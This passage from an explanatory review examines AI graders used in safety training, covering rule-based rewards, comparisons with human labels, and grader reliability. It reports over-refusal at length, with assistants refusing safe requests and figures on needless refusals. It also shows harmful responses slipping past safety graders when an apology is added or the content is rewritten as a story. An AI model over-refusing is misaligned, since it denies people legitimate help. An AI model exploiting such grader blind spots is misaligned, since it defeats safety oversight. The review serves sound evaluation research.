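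OpenAI's researchers checked the grader against their gold set of 518 responses: 268 to requests the assistant should answer, 132 to requests that called for a hard refusal and 118 to requests that called for a soft refusal. The table shows that larger graders were more accurate, and how often the finished reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

| Grader | Accuracy on the gold set | Ranking errors, safe requests | Ranking errors, hard refusals |
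|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 68.1% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large | 93.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance on yes-or-no questions. The largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, was right about threatening language 99.6% of the time, but only 82.9% of the time about whether a response fully answered the request. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tuned the instructions on the gold set. Weak graders mainly made the trained assistant refuse too much. As grader size increased, over-refusal fell and safety stayed about the same.

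### From answers to a reward

The rules' contribution is a weighted sum, which OpenAI adds to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, so human labels still supply part of the reward. Each $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader, and $w_i$ is its weight. The probabilities cover single propositions and five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The program calculates each class probability by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. A hard refusal has 20 weights, one for each of its 15 propositions and the five classes.

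The program finds the weights by minimising a hinge loss. For each pair of responses in which the policy ranks one above the other, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\bigr)$$

The loss is zero when the better response leads by at least one point. If it leads by 0.3, the loss is 0.7, and if it trails by two points, the loss is 3.

A language model writes these responses to specification, so no rater has to rank them. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, it writes one perfect refusal, two with faults such as a lecture or an irrelevant remark, and one response that does what the user asked. The program checks that each response has the intended qualities and tries again if it doesn't. OpenAI made four responses for each of about 6,700 prompts, although about 300 prompts per category were enough. Fitting the weights takes a couple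 of minutes on a laptop because there are so few of them.

### Scoring one refusal by hand

Suppose a user asks for malicious code disguised as a website, and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Only a criminal would ask." The grader might assign a probability of 95% to an apology, 98% to a statement of inability, 90% to judgmental language and 1% to disallowed content. These numbers are invented, and the example uses only four propositions and three of the five classes.

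The reply is ideal if it apologises, declines, doesn't judge the user and contains nothing disallowed. It is unacceptable if it judges the user but contains nothing disallowed.

- Ideal: 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.092
- Unacceptable: 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891
- Disallowed: 0.010

These add up to 0.993, and dividing each by that total gives 0.093, 0.897 and 0.010. Mu and colleagues tested simple hand-chosen weights of 1 for an ideal response, −1/3 for an unacceptable one and −1 for a disallowed one. With those weights, the rule score is 0.093 − 0.897/3 − 0.010 = −0.22.

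If the assistant drops the remark about criminals and the probability of judgmental language falls to 2%, the same calculation gives 0.95. The next table adds a response that supplies the code, along with invented helpfulness scores for all three.

| | Refusal with insult | Plain refusal | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule score | −0.22 | 0.95 | −1.00 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
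| Total reward | 0.38 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

The plain refusal scores highest, but only 0.15 points above the malicious code, so that pair has a hinge loss of 0.85. The insulting refusal scores below the code, although the policy ranks any refusal above disallowed content here. Multiplying the rule weights by ten would put the responses in the right order, with gaps of well over one point. In OpenAI's tests, a medium-sized assistant refused in the ideal style only 3% of the time with the hand-chosen weights, compared with 68% with weights ten times as large and 77% with fitted weights.

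### OpenAI's comparison with human labels

Mu and colleagues trained three large assistants. One learned only from helpfulness data, another also learned from human safety labels, and the third also learned from the written rules. Researchers on the team then judged the responses without knowing which assistant had written them. They decided that 283 of the requests were safe to answer and 70 needed a hard refusal. The team also ran automatic tests, including one on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and one on 198 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming.

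| | Helpfulness data only | Human labels | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with nothing unsafe, judged by people | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Safe requests answered, judged by people | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| Responses with nothing unsafe, automatic test | 87.0% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Safe requests answered, automatic test | 97.8% | 84.4% | 95.0% |
| Responses with nothing unsafe, WildChat | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
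| Safe requests answered, XSTest | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The automatic tests reuse the propositions that trained the rule-based assistant, so they could share its grader's mistakes. The human evaluation shows the same pattern, which reduces this concern.

Mu and colleagues summarized the human evaluation with an F1 score, a kind of average that is low if either safety or usefulness is low. The rule-trained assistant scored 97.1, the assistant with no safety data 95.8, and the human-label assistant 91.7, so by this measure training on the human labels was worse than using no safety data. But the score gives a percentage point of needless refusals about the same weight as a percentage point of unsafe responses. A developer who considers unsafe responses much worse could reasonably choose the human-label assistant.

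The 97.3% figure may also overstate the rule-trained assistant's safety, because it counts responses to every request, and four-fifths of the requests were safe. If all its unsafe responses were to the 70 requests that called for a refusal, it failed on about one in seven of them.

The human-label assistant probably refused most often on borderline requests from real users. In the automatic test, it answered 95.5% of the 198 safe requests from XSTest, but 84.7% of safe requests overall. This implies that it refused about 40% of the other 85, which a moderation filter had flagged in real conversations.

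### Why the human-label assistant refused so much

The first assistant trained with human labels refused every safe request because the labeled data contained too few examples where refusing was wrong. Safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause the problem. Careless rating is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI's raters were experienced and had detailed guidelines.

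The human-label results in the table come from the second assistant, which was trained after the researchers added bad refusals to the data. They drew these refusals from a list of only about 50, but an assistant can refuse in many more ways. Grading by rules doesn't require a similar example in the data. Whenever the assistant refuses needlessly during training, the grader detects the refusal and the reward falls.

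OpenAI's experiment therefore changed more than the grader. The rule-trained assistant also had example responses that the researchers designed to cover each kind of fault, and its grades went directly into the reward instead of through a reward model trained on comparisons. OpenAI could have isolated the grader's effect by asking its raters to rank the same designed responses.

Another test suggests that the human labels were still useful. The researchers added the rule score to the score from the reward model trained on human labels, and trained a medium-sized assistant on the sum. The share of safe requests it answered rose from 75% to 92%, while the share of responses with nothing unsafe fell only from 99% to 96%. Penalising refusals directly corrected most of the over-refusal without replacing any labels.

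The raters and the automatic system also disagreed about which requests deserved a refusal. For the rule-trained assistant, a model decided whether each prompt called for an answer, a hard refusal or a soft refusal, while the raters decided this for the human-label assistant. The raters agreed with 85% of the automatic labels for prompts to answer, 90% for hard refusals and 96% for soft refusals. The two assistants were learning different behaviour on about 12% of the 5,871 training prompts. The raters wanted a refusal on roughly 430 prompts that the model labelled safe to answer, and the reverse happened on about 250. Some of the apparent over-refusal may come from the raters' stricter reading of the policy, and Mu and colleagues don't report which reading was more often correct.

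They also cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the size of the gold set, to try to compare the methods with equal amounts of human work. The resulting assistant was slightly less safe than the one trained on the full data, and it refused safe requests slightly more often. The gold set is needed only to correct the instructions of a grader that can already do most of the task, while a reward model has to learn what the policy allows from the 518 labelled responses.

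### A judge that reads the policy

In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a reward model reads the relevant part of the safety policy and scores the response as a whole, rather than checking yes-or-no propositions. This lets it weigh considerations that no proposition covers, but it also has to make the broader kind of judgment that Mu and colleagues had found models less accurate at.

The judge works at two stages. OpenAI first gives a helpful-only model the policy text for a category of request and has it write out its reasoning and an answer. The judge filters these examples, and OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts before fine-tuning the assistant on them, so the assistant learns to recall the policy without being shown it. The same judge supplies the reward during reinforcement learning, so if it misreads the policy, the error could affect both the examples and the reward.

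With this method, the assistant also reasons about the rules before it answers, whereas in Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards only the grader sees them. OpenAI reported that o1, the first model trained this way, resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models differed in much more than their safety training, and OpenAI's announcement didn't include a version of o1 trained on human safety labels, so the comparison can't isolate the grader's effect.

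### Comparisons since 2025

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, compared rule-based and human labels on the same responses. They had GPT-4 write a pool of safety rules and kept 100 that overlapped little. For each pair of responses in Anthropic's dataset, a small model picked the five rules on which the two seemed to differ most. Llama-3-70B scored both responses on those rules, and the one with the higher average was labeled as preferred. Li and colleagues then trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels, and tested both models on the safety part of RewardBench.

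| Training labels | Overall safety score | Prompts the assistant should answer | Questions it should decline (Do Not Answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.7 | 96.4 | 77.2 |
| 1,000 human | 92.4 | 95.8 | 76.1 |
| 1,000 rule-based | 93.6 | 91.6 | 85.7 |
| 5,000 human | 91.2 | 94.0 | 72.8 |
| 5,000 rule-based | 93.7 | 89.6 | 90.1 |

Li and colleagues' rule-based labels gave better overall scores, but they made the reward model worse at favouring an answer over a refusal when the request was safe. In OpenAI's experiment, the rules reduced over-refusal. The results probably differ because OpenAI's rules explicitly penalise refusing a safe request, while Li and colleagues designed theirs to measure safety.

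The human labels were at a disadvantage here too. Li and colleagues sampled from the whole dataset, which is mostly helpfulness comparisons. In those, the rater had picked the more helpful response, and the rules replaced that choice with a judgment about safety. The experiment also tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how an assistant trained on either set of labels would behave.

In another test, Li and colleagues compared ways of using an AI grader on newly generated responses. When GPT-4 chose the better response without any rules, the resulting safety score was 93.4. Using five rules drawn at random for each pair, much as in Constitutional AI, led to 93.3, and using all 100 rules led to 93.9. Only the five specially selected rules did clearly better, at 95.1. So written rules made little difference by themselves, and most of the gain came from applying relevant ones.

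Lyu and Rahmani found a larger effect from the way a model applies rules. They had Llama-3.3-70B label 443 pairs of responses in two ways. In one, it answered narrow questions, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the response was a refusal, and eight fixed rules turned its answers into a verdict. In the other, it read descriptions of the same rules and gave the verdict itself. The two methods gave opposite verdicts on 93 pairs, about one in five. An assistant trained on the fixed-rule labels refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 45.6% for an assistant trained on the direct verdicts. Both refused about 85% of toxic prompts.

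The pairs were selected using the fixed-rule method, which may have favoured it. Fixed rules also carry forward any mistake in the answers they are applied to. When Lyu and Rahmani checked the model against six human raters, it was wrong in 43 of 182 cases about whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions. In all 43, it labelled the prompt as a request for instructions when most raters had not. On a sensitive topic, that mistake can result in a refusal being graded as justified when the rules would otherwise have graded it as unjustified.

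Lyu and Rahmani didn't train an assistant on human labels, and other recent work also tends to compare automatic methods with each other. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents with a detailed scoring guide, tests that guide against simpler rules, a safety classifier and preference pairs scored with the same guide. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses rewards modelled on OpenAI's rule-based rewards, but most of the points come from a ready-made safety classifier. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, found that training with an automatic judge sharply reduced harmful compliance, though the judge still passed, with high confidence, some responses that people labelled harmful.

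## Are AI graders more reliable than human raters?

AI graders usually give the same verdict when they judge the same response again, and the better ones match a human panel's judgment about as well as one member of the panel does. But a single AI grader makes the same mistake on every response of a given kind, so training on its labels can produce a worse assistant than training on human labels, even if the grader makes fewer errors.

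Reliability here covers whether a grader gives the same answer twice, whether it agrees with people, and whether it is right. Suppose a grader labels a response safe if it contains an apology and harmful otherwise. In a gold set, 480 of the 500 safe responses contain an apology, as do 20 of the 500 harmful ones. The grader always gives the same answer twice and matches 96% of the human labels, but it passes every harmful response that contains an apology. Reinforcement learning rewards responses the grader wrongly approves, so they may become more common.

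### Does the grader repeat itself?

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Command R families repeatedly judge which response in each pair was safer. They turned off random sampling, which should make a model give the same output every time. One Mistral model changed none of its verdicts, but GPT-4o changed 3.1% and GPT-4 Turbo 5.7%. The changes nearly cancelled out in the totals.

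Current models aren't perfectly consistent either. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to check medical answers against written criteria. With random sampling on, 7.3% of its verdicts changed when it graded the same answers against the same criteria a second time.

Rewording the grader's instructions can have a much larger effect. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts around one definition of harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each one to grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. It judged 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful under one prompt and 37.5% under another. Even prompts that shared a structure and framing and differed only in phrasing gave results up to 20.1 points apart.

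Most of this instability came from copyright requests. Averaged over the six models, the harmful share ranged from about 6% to 18% across the prompts, a difference of 12 points. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the set, and their harmful share moved by 39.6 points, enough to account for about 10 of the 12. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably dispute whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. For chemical and biological requests, the share moved by only 4.3 points, though that is large relative to an average of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate.

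### Does it agree with people?

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared three GPT models with 112 people who had rated the 350 DICES conversations. They measured how closely each model's verdicts correlated with the share of raters who called a conversation unsafe. When GPT-4 analysed each conversation before rating it, its yes-or-no verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with that share, higher than that of 81% of the individual raters. GPT-4o did about as well as the median rater, and GPT-3.5 did worse than about two-thirds of the raters.

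An individual rater is not hard to beat on this test, because each rater's verdicts reflect their own mistakes and personal standards, which the average smooths out.

GPT-4's disagreements with the majority look more like the result of a consistently different standard than like random errors. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people called safe, and in 15 of these the chatbot had made a biased remark or failed to object to one from the user.

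Movva and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups of raters than with others. They found no clear difference among the ten combinations of race and gender, but the groups were so small that the test could have missed meaningful differences. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe. Its predictions were almost unrelated to the actual ratings, so this grader could not have replaced the raters for learning which groups object to which conversations.

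Other early comparisons were less favourable to AI. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reported that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's graders matched the majority of three safety annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. If people are right 75% of the time and err independently, one person would match the majority of three others on about 67% of pairs, so these graders were roughly as good as one such person. The annotators had trained on a detailed rubric that the graders did not receive, which probably lowered the match. No grader reached 60% agreement on self-harm.

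In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) checked a newer grader, GPT-4.1-mini. They were studying assistants that learn to please users at the users' expense, for example by encouraging someone to take up smoking, and the grader scored how far each response did this. The three researchers scored 150 of the same responses without seeing the grader's scores. They then left out each researcher in turn and compared that person's scores and the grader's scores with the average of the other two researchers' scores.

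Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 for the grader and 0.807 for the person left out. The grader did slightly better at ranking the responses from least to most harmful, with a correlation of 0.831 against 0.822. The two measures differ because alpha also penalises scores that are too high or too low overall, and the grader scored harmful advice as milder than the researchers did.

A constant gap of this kind matters little in comparisons but lets some harmful responses past a fixed threshold, as happens with a rater who has grown more tolerant. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use the scores to track changes during training and warn against reading them as absolute levels of harm.

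### Checks against physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, provides physician-written criteria for each conversation, such as whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance. An AI grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of these conversations to Japanese healthcare and tested several current models as graders, using a translation of HealthBench's grading prompt.

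For the gold set, two physicians independently judged one answer per conversation, and a group centred on the paper's physician co-authors settled their disagreements. This produced 997 verdicts. The table's first column of figures gives the balanced F1 score, which here is close to the share of matching verdicts because answers met about half the criteria. The second gives the average error in a conversation's total score, where full marks are 1.

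| Grader | Match with the settled verdicts (F1) | Average error in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | 0.144 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | 0.197 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | 0.226 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 |
| The two physicians, compared with each other | 0.756 | 0.235 |

The graders' scores measure agreement with settled verdicts, while the physicians' score in the last row measures their agreement with each other before anyone had corrected their mistakes. The graders' higher scores therefore don't show that they are more accurate. If two physicians were equally accurate and erred independently, their agreement of about 76% would mean that each was right about 86% of the time.

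On this reading, one physician would match the settled verdicts about as often as the best graders, and more often than GPT-6.1-Sol. The two physicians actually scored 0.858 and 0.898 against those verdicts, but their own judgments had helped decide the verdicts.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a fairer test, in which three physicians and an automated grader each made 1,296 judgments about one model's clinical answers. The study compared the grader with the majority of the three physicians. It compared each physician with the other two, with a fourth settling any splits, so that no physician's own label counted in their favour. The grader scored 0.930 and the physicians averaged 0.904, a small difference that could be due to chance.

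AI graders can agree well with human raters on average and still have specific weaknesses. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), strong graders came close to the agreement of individual physicians but rarely abstained from judging.

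A newer or larger model is not always a better grader. On DICES, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4. In Hisada and colleagues' test, an open model with 27 billion parameters did as well as Claude Opus 5.5, and step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered its score. Size mattered much more in OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards, where the smallest graders could barely do the task.

### Apologies, order and style

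A grader can agree with people for the wrong reasons. Safe responses often begin with an apology, so a grader that treats an apology as a sign of safety will usually match human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by adding a sentence of apology to the start of an otherwise unchanged response. A chatbot might apologise for being unable to help, then write the conspiracy-theory tweets the user requested anyway. The two versions are equally harmful, so the grader should call a tie.

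GPT-4 Turbo judged the apologetic version safer 97 percentage points more often than the original, and GPT-4o did so by 83 points. Command R favored the original by 49 points, while the apology hardly affected the larger Command R Plus's judgments.

The effect was smaller when the graders compared responses from two different models, where adding apologies to one model's responses changed its share of wins by up to 15 points. Answer order mattered more here, and swapping the two responses shifted the result by up to 29 points. Lengthening a response without changing its meaning had little effect.

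Developers can correct for order effects by presenting each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did at Google. The effect of apologies is harder to remove. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority verdict of three models, two of which had opposite order preferences. This jury was much less sensitive to apologies and order than most single graders, but both still influenced it. Graders that agreed more with people were not consistently harder to mislead, so developers need to test both how well a grader agrees with people and how easily it is misled.

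In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 responses, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and matched those labels at least 99% of the time. The researchers then ran four open models built for safety grading. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each model passed as safe.

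| Grader | Original responses | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

With 50 harmful responses, two percentage points correspond to one response, so the changes for HarmBench's classifier and ShieldGemma are substantial, while Llama Guard's is negligible. The bulleted lists worsened the performance of these classifiers only slightly, if at all.

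Both studies used graders from 2024 or earlier, so we can't apply their figures to current models. Zhang's results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that a 2026 model can still be sensitive to phrasing, though they concern the phrasing of the grader's instructions rather than of the response being graded.

### Is it measuring harm at all?

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that the field adopted AI judges before establishing what those judges measure. Borrowing from the social sciences, they call a measurement unreliable if repeating it gives scattered results, and invalid if it consistently captures something other than what the researcher meant to measure. A judge that reacts to apologies instead of harm is invalid in this sense, and repeating the test would not expose the problem.

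They object mainly to how researchers defend a grader, which is typically by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. The human scores may themselves be poor measurements, and the comparison is often careless. In one widely used set of human ratings of summaries, raters scored "fluency" on a five-point scale, using a short definition. Of three papers that tested AI judges on these ratings, one gave the judges the original definition with irrelevant wording added, one wrote its own definition, and one gave none. The scales in these papers ranged from three points to a hundred.

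Chehbouni and colleagues argue that an assistant can look better than it is when related models write its training data, grade that data and test the assistant. They also argue that AI graders agree with each other more than people do, so using them instead of people on contested subjects such as hate speech hides real disagreement.

If the human labels are bad, a grader's agreement or disagreement with them is no evidence of how reliable it is. This problem is less serious for settled verdicts like those in Hisada and colleagues' gold set than for raw labels, because the physicians had to resolve their differences first.

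AI graders can match physicians' verdicts well only if the criteria are right. Hisada and colleagues graded answers to a question about chest pain using criteria translated from a Brazilian case. One criterion required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. The grader applied it as written, and none of the 54 answers met it. When the criterion was corrected to Japan's number (119), 48 of the 54 met it, and the total score of one answer from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84. Some faults were in HealthBench itself, including a criterion that deducted eight points for correct first aid.

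Chehbouni and colleagues also cite studies in which judges favoured answers from their own model family. Later work weakens that claim. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge may choose its own wrong answer over a better one because the question is too hard for it. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong one from another model and asked again. If the judge still chose the wrong answer, favouritism could not be the reason.

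On average, this explained about 90% of the self-preference that the methods of four earlier studies detected, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. But on general instructions, Gemma 2 9B was still 23 points more likely to choose its own inferior answer than another model's. The judges, which included Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, were tested on tasks such as mathematics, coding and summaries, so the result applies only indirectly to judgments of harm.

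When AI models grade harmfulness, the choice of judge may matter more than self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two inexpensive older models, to judge whether replies from chatbot counsellors were harmful. It found no sign of self-preference, but the two judges agreed on only about 41% to 62% of replies, depending on the chatbot.

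Chehbouni and colleagues accept that AI judges could spare people from labelling traumatic material. They don't call for abandoning these judges, but want developers to validate each one for the particular task it will do.

### Seventy-five per cent can beat ninety

Suppose a preference dataset contains 1,000 pairs of responses, each with a right answer, and 100 of the pairs are about doses of medicine. Human raters are right 75% of the time on every subject and err independently. An AI grader is wrong on all 100 pairs about doses and right on the other 900.

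| | Human raters | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels overall, one label per pair | 750 | 900 |
| Right labels on doses | 75 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Right after a majority vote of five | About 90% | 90% |
| Right after a majority vote of eleven | About 97% | 90% |
| What a reward model learns about doses | To score the right response higher | To score the wrong response higher |

The human labels train the better reward model even without extra votes. If the dose pairs have enough in common, the model learns from them together, and three in four of the human labels favour the right response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit to those labels scores the right response 1.1 points higher. That gap is smaller than it should be, but the order is correct. The grader's labels all favour the wrong response, so collecting more of them only reinforces the wrong rule.

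An ordinary check on a gold set of 100 random pairs would favour the grader, which would score about 90 to a human rater's 75 or so. The developer would see the problem only by sorting the results by subject and noticing that all ten or so of the grader's mistakes concern doses.

Adding a few human labels would not fix this. If people supplied half the labels on doses, only 37.5% of all the labels on doses would favour the right response. People would have to supply more than two-thirds of them for the right response to have a majority. It would be cheaper to find the weak subject and have people label all of it.

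Using three AI graders would help if each were weak in a different subject, because the other two would outvote the one that was wrong. It wouldn't help if all three were wrong about the same subject, such as doses, which is a real risk when models have learned from similar data. Human errors aren't always independent either. Anthropic's crowdworkers favored responses with broken web links, and some of OpenAI's raters favored those with American hotline numbers. But a developer can recruit raters with different habits, while another run of the same grader will have the same weakness.

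### When the policy changes

Few real graders are wrong about every item on a subject, but Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found similarly clustered errors in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an ordinary safety policy and then changed it. One new version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including questions about where to find help.

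On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed about 5% on average. The graders were also about as accurate with no policy as with the ordinary one, which suggests that they were mostly applying a standard from their own training.

If a new policy changes the correct verdict on 15% of prompts, a grader that was always right under the old policy and ignores the new one is still right 85% of the time. All its mistakes fall on subjects where the two policies differ, which is where the developer most needs the grader to apply the new policy.

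The graders could follow unusual rules. When Alloula and colleagues told them that only ball sports were unsafe, most made no mistakes. The Claude models were among the exceptions, getting 15% to 45% of verdicts wrong on dangerous prompts unrelated to sport. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed any mention of safety, the graders made more than twice as many of the required changes. They still didn't make all of them, but the wording of the policy was evidently not the main obstacle.

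Missing knowledge was easier to supply. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the graders' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. Alloula and colleagues caution that graders that adapt more readily to new information will also be more vulnerable to false information.

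## Do written rules settle disagreement about harm?

A written policy can settle what a word such as "harmful" means, but people and AI graders still disagree about how it applies to particular responses. When three leading models of 2025 graded responses against the same published policy, pairs of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of verdicts. A few people at the developer also now decide contested questions for everyone when they write the policy, whereas crowdworkers used to decide them one label at a time.

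### Shared definitions

Two raters can disagree about which response is more helpful because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other, emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer should fix this kind of disagreement by improving the instructions. If the raters understand the word the same way and still disagree, their values differ, and better instructions won't help.

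Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) found in *Value Imprint* that people can learn to apply shared definitions consistently. Five researchers sorted items from Anthropic's dataset into seven categories of human value, such as information seeking, duty and accountability, and justice and rights. They discussed the categories and practised over several rounds, then labelled the same 200 items independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85. If those items had the same mix of values as the 6,501 the team labelled in total, two researchers chose the same category about 89% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

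Obi and colleagues labelled values rather than harm, which was probably easier. About two-thirds of the items fell into two categories, seeking information and gaining knowledge, and a rater can see that a user wants information without judging whether the answer is dangerous. Chehbouni and colleagues were also researchers using their own categories, but when they judged whether responses in the same dataset were acceptable, their kappa was only 0.50. Obi and colleagues don't report how well they agreed before their discussions, so we don't know how much the codebook contributed.

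### Three graders, one policy

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how consistently AI graders apply a detailed policy. They had language models write more than 410,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one request, the user asks for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. OpenAI's models answered a sample of these requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read all of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave, and judged whether each response complied.

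Over 5,000 responses, Claude agreed with o3 67.5% of the time and with Gemini 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed 76.8% of the time. Fleiss's kappa was 0.42. Claude was the strictest, finding fault with 48.1% of the responses, compared with 35.5% for o3. Strictness explains only part of the disagreement between these two. The figures imply that Claude objected to about 22.5% of the 5,000 responses when o3 did not, and that o3 objected to about 10% when Claude did not.

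The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the policy, not to carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied an accurate outline of other topics. The o3 grader passed the response because it contained nothing false, but Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. In another case, the assistant gave an example of how a bank might assess loan risk. Claude accepted it as educational, but under o3's reading, the assistant also needed to say that it was not a licensed financial adviser.

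Graders would probably agree more often on ordinary requests, since Zhang, Sleight and colleagues deliberately created difficult ones. The experiment had no human graders, so it doesn't show whether people would apply the same document more consistently.

Graders may agree that two responses are acceptable without settling which is better, because a policy that only separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones doesn't determine which of two acceptable responses should get the higher reward. When a user in a dangerous area asked for help making weapons, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to stay protected, while others only refused, and all the responses passed. BeaverTails crowdworkers faced a similar problem when they had to rank two safe answers.

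### Rewording a vague rule

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution. They had five open models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, one about universal equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%.

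Some of this disagreement may be about whether a rule applies. If the rule is to "recognize a right to universal equality" and the response is a cake recipe, one grader may pass it because it denies nobody's rights, and another may fail it because it doesn't recognise any. Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule is relevant, as He and colleagues point out. In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) let the grader in their benchmark answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each rule.

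Graders can also read a relevant rule literally or according to its purpose. Without instructions, all five models in He and colleagues' study tended towards the broader, purpose-based reading, though the strength of this tendency varied by model and rule. Telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation, based on how courts read statutes, usually made them agree more. But for the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the 12 methods increased agreement.

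He and colleagues then tried rewording the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording using all 12 methods of interpretation. The researchers measured disagreement as the entropy of the 12 verdicts, which is 0 when they all match and 1 when they split evenly. An 11-to-1 split gives 0.41. The table, which shortens the rules slightly, shows average disagreement over 5,000 conversations not used to choose the wording.

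| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe anyone's privacy, property or other rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone torture, slavery or cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |

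The drop is large, but at least part of it probably comes from making the rules less demanding. A neutral account of the Roman slave trade fails a rule that requires opposing slavery but passes one that only forbids condoning it. Almost every ordinary response passes the second version, so the 12 verdicts tend to agree. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts aren't necessarily the ones the rule's author wanted. They also tested the revisions with only one model, so different models might still disagree.

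### One broad principle or many specific ones

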